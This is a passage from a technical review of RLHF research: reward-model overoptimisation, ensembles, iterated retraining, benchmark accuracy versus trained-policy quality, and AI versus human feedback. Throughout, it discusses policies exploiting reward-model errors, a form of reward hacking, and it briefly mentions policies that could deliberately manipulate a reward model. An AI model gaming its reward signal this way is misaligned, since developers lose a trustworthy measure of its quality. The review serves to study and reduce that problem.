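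The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different judges. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so any mistake the proxies shared with it would count as an improvement in the final score. PaLM 2 had no such connection to the reward models it was checking. Ensembles delay overoptimisation in both studies, but the claim that they eliminate it holds only in the simulated setting.

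### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Anthropic did this about once a week while developing an early assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. Each policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons were of answers mostly written by models that had not been through RLHF, while two thirds of the second's came from best-of-n answers and from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come from extra data.

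Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what repeated retraining should achieve. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model in each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Each round then contributes a gain of $R_{\text{RL}}(d/k)$, and the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k)$$

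Retraining thus adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the gold reward, so each round adds less than the one before. For a fixed $d$, going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, while going from three to four adds $0.29\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$. They did not test this prediction and expected it to fail when the rounds became very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and the same gold model that Coste and colleagues used. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below its starting level. When each round restarted from the SFT model, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Most of the improvement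 came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from more data, since the last reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models also improved when Wolf and colleagues kept the number of comparisons constant, which agrees with Anthropic's test. The first round was also a weak baseline, because its 1,000 comparisons were fewer than Gao's proxies had needed to do noticeably better than guessing.

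The experiment doesn't confirm the prediction, although the shrinking gains look like Gao's logarithm. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, so that the distances add up. Wolf and colleagues also tried this method, and it did worst. A policy that had overoptimised in an early round couldn't recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. The best method restarted the policy from the SFT model each time and kept only the improved reward model.

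Fresh answers alone don't prevent the decline if the reward model stays fixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online DPO. The judge that labelled the pairs was a language model that could reason in writing before its verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its best would beat the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge finished slightly higher, at 542.

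Raychev and colleagues found the same hump with newer models and a different kind of reward model, but they did not fit a curve in KL divergence, so their results don't test Gao's formula.

### How much more data helps

The least regular part of Gao's results was the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for it. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point and learns from $M$ comparisons, they prove that its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

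$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, $K$, reflects how selective the policy can be. The best-of-16 example has a $K$ of 1.84, so the gain can't exceed $1.92\,\sigma$. A perfect judge who picked the best of 16 answers would gain $1.77\,\sigma$ on average, which is close to the limit. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of that many draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average.

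The theorem explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise with the square root of the KL divergence. But it only sets a ceiling, so it doesn't predict how steeply the gold reward falls after the peak. For developers, it suggests letting the KL budget grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model then wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the number of answers at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward and recorded the gain at that peak. They also reweighted the same answers to imitate the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty.

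The peak gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

The gains from more data are therefore very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase, but

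$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{6.40}} \approx 1.40$$

so the term $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40%. The total gain can grow by a different percentage because of the constant $a$.

The exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies with clean labels. The choice hardly matters within the tested range, but it does for extrapolation. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add as much reward as the first if $\log M$ is right, but only about 77% as much if $\sqrt{\log M}$ is right.

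Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest proxy dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the greater variety of prompts may account for much of the improvement. Adding more comparisons on the same prompts could produce a different curve.

All the results come from selecting or reweighting answers that one fixed model had already written. The experiments used no human-labelled comparisons and trained no policy. PPO can lead a policy to write answers very different from the fixed model's, and reward models tend to be least reliable on such answers. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing human preferences and policy training next.

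### The evidence from human raters

The hump first appeared two years before Gao's paper, in an experiment with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers used PPO to train summarisation policies with KL penalties of different strengths. They asked paid labellers to compare each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the predicted preferences became negatively correlated with the labellers' actual preferences.

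The results of Bai and colleagues are less clear. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against only one. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then drifted apart, with the unused model giving lower scores, but this gap doesn't show that quality fell. Both reward models also started from similar pretrained models, which could hide errors they shared, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out.

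When crowdworkers compared versions of Anthropic's assistant from different points in training, its ratings rose, though less than the reward model had predicted. Much of this shortfall arose because the predictions used single answers to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. In a separate test with a 52-billion-parameter reward model, ratings for best-of-n kept rising up to 64 answers, the largest number tried. Neither test showed ratings clearly peaking and then falling. The reward models were far larger than any of Gao's proxies, so the peak may lie beyond the amount of optimisation Bai and colleagues tried.

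The best comparison of human and simulated judges comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a low-cost simulator for research on preference fine-tuning. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO, best-of-n and best-of-n cloning. They ran the experiment three times, each with a different source of labels, and had the same kind of source judge the final models. To measure how consistent the labels were, they recorded how often a new label differed from the majority of three others.

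| Source of the labels | Labels that differ from the majority | Does the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of the labels flipped | 43% | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 10% | No |

As the proxy reward increased, the win rate rose and then fell with human labels, but only rose with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. This happened even though GPT-4's labels matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other, 65% compared with 66%. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that policies could be optimised much further than they could. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO under the single GPT-4 prompt, but people gave PPO the higher win rate, 55% to 51%.

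*AlpacaFarm* attributes the difference mainly to inconsistent labels, which produce a less accurate reward model. Noise can't be the only cause, because Gao's labels had none and the hump appeared anyway. Gao's proxies, however, were all smaller than the gold model they imitated, some by a factor of 2,000. Noisy labels and small proxies probably both produce a reward model that is wrong often enough for optimisation to find its errors.

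The summarisation and AlpacaFarm experiments are good evidence that the hump is real, but neither tests the formula with people. AlpacaFarm plots win rates against the proxy reward, not KL divergence. The later studies of DPO, ensembles, retraining and data size all used models as judges. The human evidence for the hump in these studies therefore comes from policies with at most about 7 billion parameters.

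### Why the constants don't transfer

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the units of the gold reward. If the gold scores were twice as large, both constants would double. Only their ratio, which determines the position of the peak, could carry over to another system.

That position also depended on the size of the proxy, the amount of data and the optimisation method in Gao's experiments, and on who provided the labels in AlpacaFarm. Wolf and colleagues moved it by retraining the reward model, and Coste and colleagues moved it out of the tested range by combining five proxies.

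Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but it didn't overoptimise sooner. In the DPO experiments, by contrast, small models declined much earlier than large ones. DPO uses the same network as both the policy and the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker reward model. The two results are compatible if the timing of the decline depends on the size of the reward model rather than the size of the policy.

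Even this stability was tested with only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. A developer can expect quality to decline at some point, but must have people judge the policy at several stages of training to find out when.

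## Whether better reward-model scores predict better trained models

Having people judge a policy at several stages of training is expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, assuming that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. This practice spread with RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues launched in March 2024.

RewardBench uses 2,985 preference pairs to measure how often a reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, by any margin. The final score averages accuracy on easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, plus a set of older preference data that counts half as much. ArmoRM, an early leader with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on the older data, for 89.0 overall.

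### Nineteen points with no visible gain

For their study of DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. They trained one model of each size on the UltraFeedback dataset alone and the other on a mix of six datasets. They tested each reward model in best-of-16 and then used it in PPO to train the same 13B policy on UltraFeedback prompts. The two averages in the table cover different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a column.

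| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B reward model trained on mixed data had the best RewardBench score, almost 19 points above the other 13B reward model, but the policy trained with it averaged 0.6 points lower. That gap is too small to show that the higher-scoring model was a worse choice, because two nominally identical PPO runs in the same study differed by half a point. Still, there is no sign that the higher score helped in PPO. In best-of-16, the higher-scoring 13B model did 1.4 points better than the other, but both 70B models did better still despite their lower RewardBench scores.

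At both sizes, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback gave the better PPO result. The PPO prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so a close match between the prompts and the reward model's training data may have mattered more than general accuracy. An experiment on school mathematics supports this explanation, because PPO with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse when the prompts came from other sources.

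### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human judges to test whether better reward-model scores predict better trained models. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random position in the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained the nine copies on these pairs with DPO, then entered them in Chatbot Arena alongside a few untuned models.

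The best of the nine policies was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best should beat the worst about 56% of the time. The starting model was rated 1178, and only four policies were clearly above it. The lowest-rated policy was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

Frick and colleagues checked which measurements of the reward models would have predicted these ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes between pairs of answers. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers also predicted the ratings, but less well. The researchers also had each reward model rank the 20 language models that had written the answers in those votes, but agreement between this ranking and people's ranking had almost no correlation with the final ratings. A reward model can rank 20 language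 models correctly on average while misjudging many individual answers, and training uses the individual judgements.

The study is evidence against using RewardBench to choose among top reward models, but not against accuracy metrics in general. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes had an advantage because the final ratings also came from Chatbot Arena. The highest correlation was 0.80, for accuracy on each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall, but with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics on the same nine models, so the best metrics probably look better than they would on new models. All nine scored well on RewardBench, and such a narrow range of scores makes any correlation hard to detect.

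### Accurate scores that barely differ

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed why even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good training. Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and REINFORCE. In the simplest case, each possible answer to a prompt has its own adjustable number, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, a training step changes the number for answer $y$ in proportion to

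$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\,\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward, and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes. The reward variance measures this spread. It is the average of $(r(y)-\bar r)^2$ over the policy's own answers.

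Suppose a policy gives three answers to "Why does bread rise?" with equal probability. Reward model A ranks them perfectly but gives them almost equal scores. Reward model B puts the two weaker answers in the wrong order but scores the best one far above both. The policy's average true reward starts at 0.500, and the last row shows it after one training step of size 1.

| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
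|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeast gives off gas, which the dough traps" | 1 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| "Because of the yeast" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| "Because the oven is hot" | 0 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.18 |
| True average after one step | | 0.501 | 0.541 |

The less accurate model improves the policy about 37 times as much in this step. Developers often rescale rewards, and multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here. But putting the scores on a standard scale would not help if A also gave a score of −50 to gibberish that the policy never writes. A's scores would then already cover a wide range, so rescaling would leave the scores of the three real answers as close together as before, or closer.

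Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward and all reward models on a common scale. One artificial reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed its scores together, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through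 the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

For the first couple of passes, training on some ordinary reward models worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from these models levelled off sooner and could reverse through overoptimisation. Variance therefore mostly affects how fast the policy improves, and accuracy affects how far it can improve before it starts exploiting the reward model's errors.

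Because the variance is computed from the policy's own answers, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that gave the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies, which a single public ranking can't show.

### Mistakes that don't matter, and some that help

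Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors barely affect training and others speed it up. An error has little effect when the policy almost never writes the answer, because the error's effect is multiplied by the answer's probability. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally doesn't become more likely, so an error in its score usually makes no difference.

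A reward-model error can help training when the policy favours a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the mediocre answer gets a push of $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$ and the best one only $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$. Training on the true reward concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, where it can stay for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored this answer −1 would steer the policy towards the best answer sooner.

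Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust the accuracy measure, so that a wrong ranking no longer counts against a reward model if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

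ArmoRM is an imperfect stand-in for people in both sets of experiments. In Frick and colleagues' human test, the policy trained on ArmoRM's preferences was rated 1189, within the margin of error of the starting model's 1178. But Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another gold model and with a GPT model as the judge.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. The method depends only on which answer ranks highest, so the gaps between scores don't matter. The policy also can't drift towards answers on which the reward model is less reliable.

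Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Accuracy on RewardBench's answer pairs predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. The difference was greatest for mathematics prompts, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

The largest test came with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most sections the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Part of that drop may come from the format, because a model that wins each comparison 80% of the time would beat all three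 wrong answers only 51% of the time if its errors were independent.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks, and each model's average result correlated closely with its RewardBench 2 score. *RM-Bench* (2024), another accuracy benchmark, likewise reports that higher-scoring reward models gave larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics.

Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with an average score of 54.1. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies. But well-matched reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with about the same average score, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may have hidden differences such as a decline late in training.

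Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of Tülu 3's base model, hardly improved the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A shared origin may matter less for offline DPO, since a reward model from the unrelated InternLM family produced the third-best policy in Frick and colleagues' test.

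*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, but a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. RRM-32B had more often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points. On one benchmark, this was true of 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

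The table lists the correlations between accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers. The figures from Wen and colleagues and from Shang and colleagues are rank correlations, and the others are ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

| Study | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | Little relation above the weakest reward models |
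| Lai and colleagues | – | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | – | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The figures from Lai and colleagues depend heavily on the one collapse. Across the six other reward models with full results in the paper, accuracy correlates with the policy's average score at 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference suggests that accuracy can be informative among similar reward models yet fail to reveal a serious flaw in one of them.

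A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), might predict training results better. It tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. This evidence concerns personalised answers rather than general assistants.

The claim that a more accurate reward model gives a better policy is only partly true. Accuracy predicts best-of-n performance fairly well, especially when the candidates differ widely and the test prompts resemble the intended use. For reinforcement learning, accuracy can rule out poor reward models but is unreliable for choosing among good ones. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the top-ranked reward model's training recipe in their own setup rather than download the model itself.

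## Experiments comparing AI feedback with human feedback

Reward models and DPO both learn from labelled comparisons, which are slow and expensive for people to produce. The claim that AI labels are as good as human ones can mean that an AI labeller makes the same choices as people, that models trained on its labels turn out equally good even where the labels differ, or that training no longer needs any human data. The experiments give the most support to the second meaning, on a small number of tasks.

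### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. They began with an assistant already trained with RLHF to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to principles drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones, and used it as the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

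This policy then wrote two answers to each provocative prompt, and a language model chose between them according to one of the principles. The probabilities it gave the two answers served as the label, so a label could be 60% to 40%. When the language model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

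The AI labels covered only harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels.

Crowdworkers compared versions of the models 10,274 times on helpfulness and 8,135 times on harmlessness. They rated the models trained with AI labels as less harmful than equally helpful models trained with human labels for both qualities. The AI-labelled models were almost never evasive, whereas the human-labelled ones often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that".

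This comparison is hard to interpret because the human-labelled model was tested by a different standard from the one used to label its training data. The workers who labelled that data had judged only harm, which favoured evasive answers. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections. On a separate 0-to-4 scale of harmfulness, the human-labelled model kept improving during training even as its harmlessness rating in the head-to-head tests fell. Also, only the AI-labelled models had first been trained on the rewritten answers. The experiment is good evidence that written principles can replace human harmlessness labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who did the labelling.

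Bai and colleagues also tested the labels directly, on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Writing out their reasoning improved the language models' choices considerably, but a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels was still slightly more accurate. Bai and colleagues expected language models larger than 52 billion parameters to match it.

### Google's direct comparison

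Lee and colleagues kept nearly everything the same except the source of the labels. Both sets of labels covered the same answer pairs, drawn from one dataset of Reddit summaries and two datasets of Anthropic's dialogues. The human labels came with the datasets. For the AI labels, PaLM 2 Large judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. They trained a PaLM 2 Extra-Small reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy of the same size with a version of REINFORCE.

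Human evaluators ranked the summaries and the answers tested for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately because many pairs were equally safe. Across all the experiments, three people assessed each of about 2,000 prompts. The last column gives estimated results for answers of equal length.

| Task and measure | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
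| Summaries: RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

RLAIF and RLHF did not differ significantly on summaries or helpful dialogue. A small difference could have gone undetected, because a comparison on 500 prompts, for example, has a margin of error of about 4 points. But the two methods were close in every row, and a large advantage for human labels would have shown up.

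Length matters more for the gain over SFT than for the comparison between the two methods. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for SFT. To adjust for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the form

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\ell_A/\ell_B\big)$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They then read off the win rate at a length ratio of 1. On summaries, the adjustment removes more than half of each method's lead over SFT. They warn that it is imperfect, since it assumes the regression has captured how length affects people's choices.

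Harmlessness is the only test on which AI labels clearly outperformed human labels, and the result has a weakness similar to the one in *Constitutional AI*. The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who compared answers within conversations, while the evaluators at Google rated single answers as harmful or harmless. An answer that avoids the question also counts as harmless, so the 12-point lead doesn't show that the RLAIF model was the better assistant.

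For Reddit summaries and one dialogue dataset, people liked a small model trained on a much larger model's labels about as much as one trained on existing human labels. These results don't establish the broader claim that RLAIF is as good as RLHF.

### Different labels, similar models

On all three tasks, reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices in held-out comparisons more accurately than those trained on AI labels.

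| Task | Accuracy with AI labels | Accuracy with human labels | Lead of human labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 |
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |

The test somewhat favours the human labels, because the held-out comparisons come from the same people as the training labels. But an 8-point gap on helpful dialogue had no visible effect on the trained policy, which fits other evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality among reasonably good reward models. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues compared two AI labelling prompts, the one that led to the more accurate reward model (77.9% versus 74.2%) led to the worse policy.

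They also compared the AI labeller's choices between summaries with people's. It matched the human choice 78% of the time, slightly above earlier researchers' estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison probably favours the AI labeller, because its figure covers only pairs on which the human labeller had been very confident. *AlpacaFarm*'s near-tie between GPT-4 and crowdworkers is better evidence that a strong model can match people's choices about as often as another person does.

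Even a much worse labeller produced a useful policy. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries itself, it matched confident human choices only 62.7% of the time. In 56% of cases, it chose the same position again after the researchers swapped the order of the summaries. The resulting policy still beat SFT in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% when the large labeller was used. Adjusted for length, both figures were 59%. One likely reason is that some of a labeller's errors cancel out when a reward model is fitted to tens of thousands of labels, especially after averaging over both orders.

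Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. The labeller rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the labeller's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeller gives a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the score is 7.4, which the researchers rescaled to between −1 and 1. With the small labeller, this direct method beat SFT on summaries 74% of the time. In helpful dialogue it won 66% of comparisons, even though the labeller and the starting policy were the same model. The direct method also beat ordinary RLAIF with the small labeller, by 60% to 40%, or 56% to 44% after adjusting for length. Part of the benefit may come from having the labeller rate fresh answers, because a reward model trained on older answers judges them less reliably.

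The training still depended on human data. The summarisation policy started from supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by Reddit users. AI labels replaced most of the human labelling at an estimated tenth of the cost or less, but the researchers still used between 3,000 and 4,000 human comparisons per task to find the labelling prompt whose labels agreed best with people's.

### Imitating the labeller instead

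A labeller that is stronger than the policy could also write answers for the policy to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether this simpler method would work as well as preference training on the labeller's feedback. Many open models of the time had gone through SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then preference training on labels from GPT-4. The second stage seemed to bring a large improvement, but it was also the first stage to use GPT-4, the stronger model.

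The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the RLAIF runs, the base model was first trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the SFT model, which was then trained on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. In the comparison runs, the base model was trained with SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions. The base models included Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models.

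RLAIF had a higher win rate than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers for every base model, usually by more than 10 percentage points. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the pairs, preference training added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results.

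This is more surprising because the same model, using the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers, which should have helped the runs that trained directly on its preferences.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. If the preference pairs contain only the student's answers, the labels mostly show which of two mediocre answers is better, and the student does better by copying the teacher.

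This can't fully explain the main experiments, because every preference pair there included an answer from the teacher, so the pairs in the runs with GPT-4 in both roles contained many good answers. Those answers may also have been too different from the policy's own, since Tang and colleagues had found that such answers add little in offline training, even when they are excellent.

A further test suggests that the base model mattered more than the source of the preference data. After DPO, Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% with pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the base model changed the win rate by more than 20 points, while swapping the data made no clear difference, given standard errors of about 1.7 points.

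Tuning may have put RLAIF at a disadvantage, because the researchers tried three learning rates for SFT but used a single learning rate and $\beta$ for every DPO run. Mahadik and colleagues later found that these two settings can determine whether DPO improves on SFT. The training was also offline, so the result may not hold for methods that label new answers during training.

The study shows that open developers had overestimated how much preference training with AI labels added to their models. It includes no human labels, so it does not show whether they would have added more. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to RLHF. People find it easier to compare two good answers than to write one, but a language model may need less computation to write an answer than to read and compare two.

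Lee and colleagues' finding that RLAIF and RLHF perform about equally well largely holds up despite this criticism. A weak SFT model would inflate the gains from both methods, but it wouldn't make them equal. Their test using the same model as labeller and starting policy also shows that AI feedback can help without a stronger labeller. But they didn't train a policy to imitate PaLM 2 Large's answers, so their experiments don't show whether that would have worked better than using the model as a labeller.

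### Datasets with human and AI labels

Developers often choose between ready-made preference datasets, and in this setting AI feedback seems to outperform human feedback. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. They sorted the datasets into human, web and synthetic groups. In the synthetic group, language models supplied the answers, the judgments or both. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

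| Dataset | Group | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate scores for each quality | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
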